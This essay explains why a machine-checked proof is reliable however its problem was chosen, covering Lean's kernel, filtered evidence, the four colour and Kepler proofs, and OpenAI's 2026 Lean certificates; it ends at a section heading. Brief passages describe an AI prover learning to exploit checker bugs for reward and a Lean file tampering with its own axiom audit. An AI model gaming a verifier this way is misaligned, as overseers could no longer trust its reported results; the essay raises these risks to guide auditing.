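# Whether a checked proof is reliable however its problem was chosen

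## Whether a proof is correct and what it shows about its prover

A mathematical proof derives a statement from axioms, the starting assumptions mathematicians accept, by steps that each follow from what came before. For most of the history of mathematics, people wrote proofs and other people read them. Computers began to carry out parts of some proofs in the 1970s, and in 2026 AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced proofs that their own systems had found. Software checked many of these proofs step by step. But the companies also chose which problems to try and which results to announce, so a reader may fairly ask how much to discount a proof for that reason.

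A valid proof establishes its theorem however the problem was chosen, but what it shows about the prover's ability depends on how often the prover failed on other problems. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open problems and produces a valid proof for only one. The theorem is as certain as it would be if the system had attempted nothing else. But the system's success rate is one in a thousand, and anyone who hears only of the success will greatly overestimate its ability.

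Selection is any process that determines which problems a system tries, which attempts its developers keep or which results they report. Capability is the rate at which a system solves problems of a stated kind, with a stated budget and stated human help. If a developer tries one problem and solves it, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the developer has learned very little about capability. One success in 1,000 comparable attempts gives an interval from about 0.003% to 0.56%, though the proof could be identical in both cases.

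### What a checker examines

Proofs in mathematical journals mix ordinary language with formulas and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. In a formal proof, the author, human or machine, writes every step in an exact logical language so that a program can check it. Mathematicians write and check such proofs in software called proof assistants, such as the widely used Lean. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in algebra, explains that users write in a fairly readable programming language, Lean translates their text into a much simpler core language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the result.

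Suppose the earlier lines of a proof establish that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. If the next line concludes that 12 is even, the kernel checks that the earlier lines have the form a rule of logic requires and accepts the step. If the line concludes that 13 is even, no rule fits and the proof fails. Validity is a relation between axioms, steps and a conclusion, so the kernel does not consider the author's name, the length of the search or the number of abandoned drafts. Logicians call a checker sound if it never accepts a proof of something that its axioms do not imply.

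This is why people who use automated search can be careless about how the search works. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which used a program to classify algebraic laws, treats its enumeration, heuristics and Python code as untrusted. Mistakes in them can cause the search to overlook an example or to submit a file that Lean rejects. They cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem, given the official encoding of the problem and the permitted axioms. The project therefore ignored its generator's label of "valid" and counted a result only once the official Lean environment had accepted it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), on a hardware design project, goes further, because no human on that project reviewed any proof. The reviewers considered only whether the proof had passed the check and whether the statement was the one they intended.

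*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) rejects this view. It claims that a mathematician who accepts OpenAI's machine-verified papers must trust the language model's proprietary chain of reasoning, as well as the Lean kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. But the mathematician doesn't need to trust the model's reasoning. If that reasoning was bad, it led either to a file that the kernel rejects or, by luck, to a proof that is valid anyway. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) rightly trusts only the checker. The objection about kernels and compilers is stronger, because it concerns the soundness of the checker, and logic can't guarantee that programmers have written a program correctly.

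### Discovery, justification and the genetic fallacy

In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) distinguished between finding an idea, which he called the context of discovery, and defending it, which he called the context of justification. One of his illustrations was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. Reichenbach observed that actual thinking is vague, jumps about and skips steps that a full exposition would need. He wanted epistemology, the theory of knowledge, to study an orderly reconstruction of that thinking and to leave the thinking itself to psychology.

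Reichenbach thought that even a published demonstration only came close to the reconstruction he had in mind, because working scientists use inexact language. A formal proof removes that inexactness. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* (2006), points out that justification, in Reichenbach's view, also needs a public that shares a language and can check one another's claims. He notes that Reichenbach's favourite word for this, "control", has the sense of the German *kontrollieren*, to check or inspect. A proof assistant provides the shared language and does the checking.

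The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* records long disputes in the philosophy of science over where to draw the distinction and what follows from it. It also describes an older view, found in Bacon and Newton, that a method of inquiry has "probative force", meaning that following the right procedure is itself part of the case for the result. That view is still sensible for much of empirical science, where a reader wants to know how the experimenters gathered their data before believing the conclusion. It does not apply to a formal proof, because the file contains the full case for the theorem and a second person can check it without knowing how it was produced.

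Judging a claim by its origin risks what logicians call the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains that the term originally described a confusion of Reichenbach's two contexts, and that an argument with valid steps and true premises succeeds whoever makes it and for whatever motive. However, Klement is mainly interested in cases where origin does count. If a belief comes from a process that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones, its origin is a good reason to think it true. The reverse inference is weaker, because an unreliable process is usually just haphazard, and a haphazard process gives no reason to think its output false. Klement gives the example of a magic eight-ball, which answers half of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

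Both points also apply to automated provers. When a company announces a proof that nobody has checked, the system's record is about the best evidence available. If nine in ten of its earlier proofs held up when experts read them, the new one probably will too. A poor record removes that support, but it doesn't make the theorem any less likely to be true than it was before the announcement. Once a sound checker has accepted the proof, the system's record, good or bad, should no longer affect our confidence in it.

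Probability theory has a name for this. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, gives the example of a sidewalk that is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, so on learning only that it is night one should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. But someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more from the hour, and the figure stays at 90%. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. An argument screens off the authority of the person who makes it in the same way:

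P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky adds two reservations, neither of which applies to a formal proof. Good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, so judging a step may take decades of experience. But a valid deduction from given axioms stays valid whatever anyone learns later, unlike a case for a claim in geology, which new facts can weaken, and formalisation reduces the argument to pure mathematics. An equation that holds only roughly for most expert opinion therefore holds strictly for formal proofs. A reader who cannot run Lean still has to take someone's word that the check passed, but this requires little trust, since anybody with the file and a computer can repeat it.

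### Why failed attempts matter to a statistical finding

Much of the suspicion of selected results comes from statistics, where it is fully justified. A researcher who tests whether a drug works usually begins from the null hypothesis that it does nothing. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of a positive result when the null hypothesis is true. Now let the researcher run twenty independent tests on twenty useless drugs. The chance that all twenty come out negative is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false finding is

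1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If a journal then publishes only the one positive result and not the other nineteen, readers will mistake a likely accident for a discovery. The unpublished tests weaken the published result as evidence because its strength depends on the error rate of the whole procedure, which was to run twenty tests and report the positive one.

If each of n independent attempts has an error rate of α, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − α)^n. A sound checker never accepts a proof of something that the axioms do not imply, so α is zero and the formula gives zero for every n. A proof found after twenty failed searches, or twenty million, is therefore as reliable as one found on the first search.

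Some mathematical arguments fall between these cases. One common test for whether a large odd number is prime picks smaller numbers, called bases, at random and runs a quick calculation with each. A prime passes with every base, but a composite number fails with at least three quarters of them, so its chance of passing with ten random bases is less than one in a million. That figure assumes that the bases were chosen at random. If someone tried hundreds of bases and printed only ten that the number passed, the list would look the same but give almost no evidence that the number is prime.

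In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) replied to Don Fallis, who had pointed out that mathematicians reject such probabilistic proofs but accept others that are incomplete, very long or partly the work of computers. Easwaran defended the practice by arguing that acceptable proofs are transferable, which means roughly that an expert can become convinced from the text and her own knowledge without relying on the author's word. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that randomised arguments also have this property on any suitable definition. A reader can rerun the primality test with fresh bases of her own, after which it no longer matters how the author picked his. Until she does, she depends on his honesty about how he selected them, whereas the reader of a formal proof never has to rely on the author's honesty about selection.

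### Filtered evidence

Selection misleads readers when they use a set of published results to draw conclusions about something beyond them. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but doesn't require him to tell everything he knows. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds have more often than empty ones. Although each fact he mentions is true and relevant, he could make a listener believe almost anything if he had enough facts to choose from.

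A simpler example with a coin shows the mistake. The coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, with both equally likely at the start. Each head therefore doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 2^3, or 8 to 1, that the coin favours heads. If the speaker's rule was to report every head and no tails, then the other seven flips were tails and the odds are 2^3/2^7, or 1 to 16. If the speaker's rule was to report those flips only when already more than 98% sure that the coin favours heads, the same report should leave the listener more than 98% sure as well. The listener has to reason from the fact that a speaker following a particular rule chose to make this report.

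The coin example also applies to a prover. If a developer publishes three checked proofs, all three theorems are true however the developer selected them. But the system solved every problem it tried if the developer fixed a list of three beforehand, and only three in ten if the developer tried ten and published what worked. A reader who doesn't know which rule the developer followed can't work out the success rate from the published proofs alone.

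Filtering can mislead readers about mathematics as well as about machines. Someone who wants a conjecture to look true could publish checked proofs of twelve special cases and withhold a counterexample. Each of the twelve theorems would deserve complete confidence, but a reader who took them as a fair sample would form a false belief about the cases left out.

Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite error of dismissing any unwelcome argument because somebody filtered it. The blue stamp is still evidence, whatever led the arguer to mention it. Critics who dismiss a checked proof because its finder picked the problem to suit a press release are making this mistake and committing the genetic fallacy.

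### The conditions for trusting a checked proof

Everything so far depends on the check working correctly. This requires acceptable axioms, a sound checker and a faithful statement, meaning one that formally expresses the original problem.

Axioms are the easiest of these to inspect, because Lean can list the ones a theorem depends on. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) is a good model. Its main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third makes equivalent objects equal when they are grouped into classes. The proofs contain no "sorry", which marks a gap to fill later, and no "native_decide", which runs a calculation as compiled code and so requires trusting the compiler too. These precautions matter because a contradiction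 among the axioms would let anyone prove anything. But the list is short and people can settle it before a search begins, which leaves little for the search to exploit.

It is harder to be sure that the checker is correct. *The Equational Theories Project* says that one can trust a Lean proof assuming the kernel is implemented correctly. *The Industrialization of Noise* reinforces this caution by citing the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that a compiler can insert hidden faults into the programs it builds. To reduce the risk, designers keep the kernel small enough for people to audit and have separately written programs check the same proof. These measures don't eliminate the risk, and in July 2026 Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

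Selection matters again if α, the chance of a false acceptance on each attempt, is above zero, because more attempts make at least one false acceptance more likely. If α is one in a million, the chance of at least one in a million independent attempts is about 63%. Real bugs are less random than this, and in some ways worse. The same program will repeat its error every time someone reruns the check, and a system whose developers reward it for accepted proofs may learn to produce proofs that trigger the error.

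A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because it receives only the formal version. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a project in kinetic theory where Lean accepted a theorem that held only trivially, because one of its classes of functions contained only the zero function. A human reviewer caught the error. Someone has to review the statement and its definitions, but this is much less work than reading the proof because they are usually far shorter. The review matters more when results are selected by whether a system could prove them, because a misstated version of a hard problem is often much easier than the problem itself. When a system attempts hundreds of formal statements, the ones it proves will therefore include a disproportionate share of misstated ones, as Google DeepMind found when it searched for proofs of problems posed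 by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

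## The four colour theorem and trust in proofs by computer

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a corner don't count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie, a former mathematics student, raised the question in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England. Mathematicians accepted a proof from 1879 that anyone could read in full, but it was wrong. They later accepted a proof from 1976 that nobody could check without a computer, and nobody has found a serious error in it.

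### Kempe's proof and its error

Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published the first of these. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains how it worked. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible, a minimal counterexample. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner. If such a map has F countries, Euler's formula implies that they have 6 − 12/F sides on average. This is less than six, so some country has at most five sides. Kempe removed such a country. The remaining map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it, and he tried to show that the missing country could always be put back without a fifth colour.

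If the missing country has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is left over for it. If it has four, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it, we trace the chain of countries that can be reached from the red neighbour by passing only through red and green countries. If this chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the chain frees red for the missing country. If it does, the chain cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts from the blue neighbour frees blue.

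Kempe's mistake was in the case of five neighbours, where he needed two swaps. Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the first swap can alter the chain on which the second depends. He saved enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem had been accepted for eleven years because its readers had missed a case, even though it was short and used no machine.

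### What Appel and Haken's computer did

To repair the proof, mathematicians replaced the five-sided country with larger groups of countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if one can always extend a four-colouring of the rest of the map to it, swapping colours or suitably changing the map where necessary, so it cannot appear in a minimal counterexample. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a minimal counterexample would have to contain one of them.

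Testing for reducibility is routine but long. In 1913 George Birkhoff studied a diamond of four five-sided countries with a ring of six others around it. The ring has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond, and swaps turn each of the other fifteen into one that does. A person can check this in an afternoon. But a ring of fourteen countries has 199,291 colourings. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who proved the theorem at the University of Illinois, estimated that checking the computer's output by hand for one of the harder configurations would take about five years of full-time work.

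Appel and Haken used discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch had invented, to show that a set is unavoidable. Each country with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k, and by Euler's formula the charges on the whole map add up to 12. Charge is then moved between countries according to fixed rules, which leave the total unchanged. Some country must therefore end up with a positive charge, so one lists every neighbourhood in which that can happen and checks that each contains a configuration from the set. Appel and Haken used 487 rules and went through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while the computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. The last months of work took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

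Appel and Haken avoided testing configurations with features that, in Heesch's experience, prevented reducibility. They allowed each test at most ninety minutes on one IBM machine or thirty on a faster one, and replaced any configuration that had not passed by then. Because of this selection, nobody could use their final list to estimate how often configurations in general are reducible. But the selection did not weaken the proof, which needs only an unavoidable set whose members are all reducible, however many candidates they discarded.

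The preprint of July 1976 listed 1,936 configurations. Appel and Haken then removed repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones, which left 1,482 in the version published in 1977. They later reduced the number to 1,405.

Before the announcement, Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of handwork and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but fifty herself. The rest took five days to repair. Haken was reassured, because a faulty configuration was easy to replace with others. An earlier attempt had depended on a single configuration. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if that configuration passed a strict test of reducibility. Heesch had already listed it as passing, and rumours of a proof spread. Shimamoto asked for another check, and after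 26 hours the computer showed that the configuration failed.

### A shorter proof and a formal proof

Many mathematicians distrusted the 1976 proof because it used a computer, but the part done by hand was at least as good a reason for doubt. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas reported in 1998 that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the part that was supposed to be checkable by hand. Ulrich Schmidt made the most thorough attempt, checking about 40% of the discharging part for his master's thesis. He found an error that took Haken two weeks to correct.

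Thomas had tried to verify the proof with Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour. They gave up after a week and spent a year working out their own proof, which they completed in the mid-1990s. It follows the same general plan, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and uses a computer for both parts. Thomas suggested that doubtful readers either write their own programs to check the two computer results or check that the published programs do what their authors claim.

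Running the published programs again is a much weaker test. Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, points out in *Formal Proof* that most "computer" errors are programmers' errors, which a rerun repeats. He began in 2000 by proving formally that part of the 1990s code was correct. He then had to ask whether his definition of "correct" was the one the rest of the argument required. To settle this, he formalised the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, so that Coq would also check how the code and the mathematics fitted together. He finished by 2005.

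Gonthier kept the 633 configurations. He proved once that whenever his testing program returns "true" for a configuration, that configuration is reducible, and Coq then ran the program on each of them. This avoided writing out a separate proof for each configuration, some of which would have run to about 20 million cases. According to his report, *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, anyone who wants to be sure that Coq proved the right theorem has to understand only the 200 or so lines that define the real numbers, maps and colourings, because Coq checks the other 60,000 or so.

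Someone who believes the result still relies on a processor, an operating system, a compiler and Coq. However, none of these was made for the four colour theorem, and people constantly test them by using them for other work. Nobody had any other use for the programs behind the earlier proofs, so a bug in one of them could have gone unnoticed.

### Tymoczko's argument that the theorem is empirical

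In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken had changed what it means to know a theorem. On the traditional view, mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on observation. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs Tymoczko's reasoning. Mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning roughly that a person can go through it and verify it. Nobody could go through the computer's calculations in a lifetime. People believe the reported results because they trust the machine, and they trust it because of what they know about how computers are built and behave. Tymoczko concluded that the computer run was a kind of experiment, that the four colour theorem was the first theorem known a posteriori, or partly from observation, and that mathematics was therefore open to the same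 kind of error as experimental science.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, to mean sometimes taking in a proof at a glance, sometimes checking it step by step, and sometimes doing the calculations by hand. Only the step-by-step check bears directly on whether the proof is valid. Formalisation does not answer Tymoczko's objection on this point, since no person will check every step of Gonthier's formal proof either.

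Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification. If a good mathematician writes a proof too complex for me to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Worries about mistakes concern whether the proof is correct. Teller is right that the concept of proof has not changed, but his reply does not refute the other half of Tymoczko's claim. Someone who relies on the machine still needs grounds for thinking that it ran properly, and those grounds look empirical. The logician Dag Prawitz accepted this but denied that it made the theorem doubtful, since a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

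Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, denied that any of this was new. A mathematician who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on her memory, her eyesight and her record of getting sums right, and her trust in these also rests on experience. The 800 mistakes Laurel Appel found suggest that calculating by hand is no safer. If trusting whoever or whatever does the calculation makes a theorem empirical, then much of mathematics was empirical before 1976. I think this is the most damaging reply to Tymoczko's claim that the proof introduced something new, although it concedes his point that observation has a role.

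Tyler Burge argued in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that we are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless we have reason to doubt it, and that this can extend to a computer's output. On his view, we have to see the printout to receive the message, but seeing it is not part of what justifies the belief, so our knowledge of the theorem could be a priori after all. This may be the right way to classify the belief, but it offers little help to someone deciding whether to hold it. Kempe's readers had the same kind of entitlement when they accepted his flawed proof for eleven years.

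In Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem, a computer went through every case on a finite list, and a separate argument showed that the list was enough. This is quite unlike the use of numerical evidence elsewhere in mathematics. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, observes that extensive calculations suggest that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, is true, but that nobody accepts them as a proof. Those calculations leave infinitely many cases untested.

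### Proof as a social process

Tymoczko assumed that individual mathematicians survey proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, thought that confidence in a proof comes mainly from a community. They described a proof as a message that a mathematician tries on colleagues, circulates in draft and submits to referees. Readers restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields, and they come to believe it if it survives all this. They wrote that mathematicians' errors "are corrected, not by formal symbolic logic, but by other mathematicians".

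They were criticising program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software works as intended. They argued that nobody would read such proofs for pleasure, teach them or build on them, so people could never come to trust them gradually and would have to believe them blindly or not at all. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that year, later praised many of their observations. But he complained that they had compared sensible engineering that ignored verification with a kind of verification that only its most naive supporters defended.

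Kempe's case, which De Millo and his colleagues used as an example, shows both the strength and the weakness of the process they describe. Another mathematician found the error, but only after eleven years. De Millo and his colleagues also report that an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. A third group then produced a proof supporting the Americans, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. Following the majority is a reasonable way to decide what to believe, but it does not show where the faulty proof goes wrong.

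People sometimes miss errors, so the number of attempts matters for proofs that only people have checked, just as it would with an unsound checker. The four colour problem attracted many false proofs, so it is not very surprising that one of them got into a journal and stayed there.

Formal checking takes over the task this social process does worst, going through thousands of tedious steps without losing concentration. The community still has to decide whether the definitions are right and the theorem is worth having. Its experience with Coq also supports trust in the checker, because every project that uses Coq tests it to some degree. Readers can therefore have good reasons to trust Coq's check of Gonthier's 60,000 lines without reading them, and so avoid the blind faith that De Millo and colleagues feared.

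Formal checking doesn't provide the understanding that mathematicians also valued. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that Appel and Haken's result looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", and Gonthier's formal proof relies on the same list of cases. Quanta Magazine (2026) still counts the theorem among the solved problems that mathematicians keep returning to.

### The de Bruijn criterion and Pollack's two questions

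Proof assistants, like other large programs, have bugs. Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the Automath proof-checking project in the late 1960s, saw that most of the software need not be trustworthy. Under what is now called the de Bruijn criterion, a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small, simple program can check.

The kernel of HOL Light, a widely used proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines of code, according to *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof*, and its creator, John Harrison, has also checked that code with other proof checkers. Coq can write out a proof witness, a full record of the logical steps, for a separate program to examine. Gonthier's witness is of manageable size because it leaves out the steps of the calculations, so an independent checker has to redo the calculations. Such a checker needs to be efficient as well as small, and efficient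 programs are usually harder to read.

Robert Pollack, a computer scientist, explained in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) how a sceptical reader should assess such a file. He imagined someone announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and separated two questions. The first is whether the file is a derivation in the stated logic. The reader can settle this without trusting the announcer's software, by running a simple checker that she has read, or even written, herself. The second is whether the formal theorem means what the announcer says it means, and for this she has to read the statement and its definitions. In Gonthier's case, she would have to read the 200 lines to answer the second question but could leave the remaining 60,000 to the checker.

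Pollack wanted to make believing a formal proof no harder than believing one in a journal. He admitted he had not entirely succeeded, because anyone who trusts a machine check relies on some knowledge of the physical world. Tymoczko was therefore right that observation plays a part, but a reader who follows Pollack's advice can keep that part small and repeat the check on different machines with different checkers.

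### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales had a practical reason to want this kind of check. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. The proof consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The full proof was not published until 2006, and *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2015) attributes the delay to these difficulties.

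Hales had already announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, in January 2003. Meanwhile, people kept finding mistakes in the published version, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) lists corrections. None of the mistakes invalidated the proof, but the referees had missed them. Hales and a large group of collaborators completed the formal proof in 2014, using HOL Light for most of it and Isabelle for one large classification of graphs. A computer can recheck the main statement in about five hours, although verifying the inequalities it relies on took thousands more. Because the proof uses two proof assistants, a reader has to trust two kernels and check that the result proved in Isabelle is the one assumed in the HOL Light proof.

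The referees' figure of 99% described their confidence in the checking, since a proof itself is either valid or invalid. If every step follows, the theorem is as certain as the axioms, but a single failed step means that the argument as written does not establish it. Kempe's proof was already invalid in 1880, when mathematicians believed it, before Heawood's paper exposed the error. Flyspeck likewise did not change whether Kepler's conjecture was true, but it gave people much better grounds for believing that they had a proof. Those grounds can still fail, as Lean's acceptance of a false disproof in July 2026 showed, but the fault then lies in a program or a definition that people can find and correct.

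## How Lean checked OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published formal proofs of ten new results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the metadata in the files gives the working time as one week. By comparison, Hales and his collaborators spent about eleven years on a formal proof of one theorem. Few readers could judge ten proofs from so many fields, but anyone with a computer can repeat the Lean check.

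### The release

OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript, a narration of the model's thinking for each solution, and a set of Lean files that it calls certificates. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the files are on the code-sharing site GitHub under an open licence.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the arguments to an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI says its staff also helped with the formal proofs, but doesn't specify how much. The company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results but does not claim human authorship of the arguments.

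One of the results is a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture in every dimension. In two dimensions, the conjecture implies that a flat shape with no dents has an area of at most 4.5 if its centre of mass lies on a point of a square grid with spacing one and no other grid point lies inside it. The general limit is (n+1)^n/n! in n dimensions.

Another result concerns sets of points in which every pair is joined by a line and each line has one of k colours. With two colours, six points are enough to guarantee a triangle whose sides are all the same colour, and with three colours it takes seventeen. OpenAI's result is that the number of points needed for k colours lies between k^(ak) and k^(bk) for some positive constants a and b, so it eventually outgrows any fixed number raised to the power k, such as 10^k. This resolves Erdős problem 183.

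In the result that drew most attention, the manuscript constructs a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of reversible operations that one can combine, such as the rotations of a cube. Roughly, a group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* notes that in the following 27 years nobody had shown whether a non-sofic group exists.

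### Statements as types and proofs as terms

Lean gives every object a type. The number 3 has the type Nat, for natural number, and a function that doubles numbers has the type Nat → Nat. Lean treats statements as types too, and a proof of a statement is a term, or expression, of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "P and Q" contains a proof of each. A proof that something holds for every n is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. The *Inductive Types* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* defines the false statement as a type with no way to build a term, so nobody can prove it without contradictory assumptions.

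Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type its author claims. Programmers are used to a simpler version of this, in which a compiler rejects code that multiplies a number by a word.

People usually write tactics rather than whole terms. Tactics are commands, such as "use induction" or "rewrite with this equation", that Lean runs to build the term. Naskrecki points out in *Introduction to Lean* that a tactic proof gives the kernel a term, just as a proof written directly as a term does, and that Lean will print the term on request. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn concludes that tactics don't need to be trusted, however complicated they are, because they must produce a term that the kernel can check.

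As with a tactic, the kernel checks only the terms, regardless of how an AI system such as Astra found its arguments. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes this combination of a small trusted kernel and untrusted terms as a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

### One small theorem from statement to check

The statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n looks too obvious to prove. Whether it needs a proof depends on how Lean defines addition, as the Lean community's *The Natural Numbers and Induction in Lean* explains. Lean builds the natural numbers from zero and a successor operation called "succ", so that 1 is succ 0 and 2 is succ (succ 0). Two rules define addition:

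```
m + 0 = m
m + succ n = succ (m + n)
```

Both rules depend on the second number. The top rule gives n + 0 = n immediately, but not 0 + n = n, because there the second number is n. Neither rule applies until we know whether n is zero or a successor, so 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction.

The author begins with the statement. In Lean it reads

```
theorem zero_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n
```

and the part after the last colon is the type that the proof must have. The argument itself is short. If n is zero, the top rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. Now assume that 0 + n = n. By the bottom rule, 0 + succ n equals succ (0 + n), which by the assumption equals succ n. So the claim holds for zero, and whenever it holds for a number it also holds for the next one.

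A person or an AI system can give Lean this argument in several ways, and the details of the resulting term vary with the method. One suitable term is

```
Nat.rec (motive := fun n => 0 + n = n)
  rfl
  (fun n ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
  n
```

Here "Nat.rec" is the principle of induction, which Lean generates from the definition of the natural numbers, and "motive" is the property to prove. The term "rfl" proves that a thing equals itself. The line below it is a function that takes a number n and a proof "ih" that 0 + n = n, and applies succ to both sides of that equation.

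The kernel now checks that the parts have the types Nat.rec requires. For this property, Nat.rec requires a proof that 0 + 0 = 0. The kernel computes the left side with the top rule, gets 0, and accepts rfl. Nat.rec also requires a function that turns any proof of 0 + n = n into a proof of 0 + succ n = succ n. The function in the term produces a proof of succ (0 + n) = succ n. The kernel applies the bottom rule to 0 + succ n and gets succ (0 + n), so the two equations match. The term therefore has the type in the statement, and Lean stores the theorem under its name so that later proofs can use it.

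If the author had instead claimed that 0 + n = succ n, Nat.rec would require a proof that 0 + 0 = succ 0. The left side works out to 0 and the right side is 1, so rfl cannot prove the equation and the kernel rejects the term. Lean also reports an error if the author tries to prove the case for succ n by citing the theorem for succ n itself, which would be circular.

The proof about non-sofic groups goes through the same stages, with a much longer term and many more definitions.

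### What an auditor looks for

When Lean accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue ticks beside it. How far a reader can trust them depends on who wrote the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution even if no one at OpenAI meant to deceive, because training can teach a system to exploit such bugs.

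The ticks can mislead even in honest work. They appear beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if it relies on a lemma with a "sorry" in it. To find such gaps, the auditor runs a command that lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean's *Axioms* explains that a "sorry" stands for a special axiom that can prove anything, so a gap in any result the theorem relies on shows up in the list.

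The same list shows other shortcuts. An author can declare new axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they are consistent. In an example from the manual, one line assumes a falsehood and the next uses it to prove that 2 = 5. Lean also adds an axiom when a proof relies on the compiler for a calculation. The term above for 0 + n = n uses no axioms, so its list is empty. Most ordinary mathematics needs some or all of Lean's three standard axioms, and an auditor should question any others.

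In OpenAI's ten main files, noze found no "sorry", no added axioms and no use of "native_decide", the command that relies on the compiler. Quartz also reports a "sorry" count of zero. The word does appear elsewhere in the repository, in a folder of files for Comparator, because those files state the theorems and use "sorry" to mark where a proof should go.

The list of axioms is still not enough to stop someone determined to cheat. A Lean file can run any program while Lean compiles it, and that program could interfere with the session that later prints the list. Comparator deals with this problem.

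### What Comparator compares

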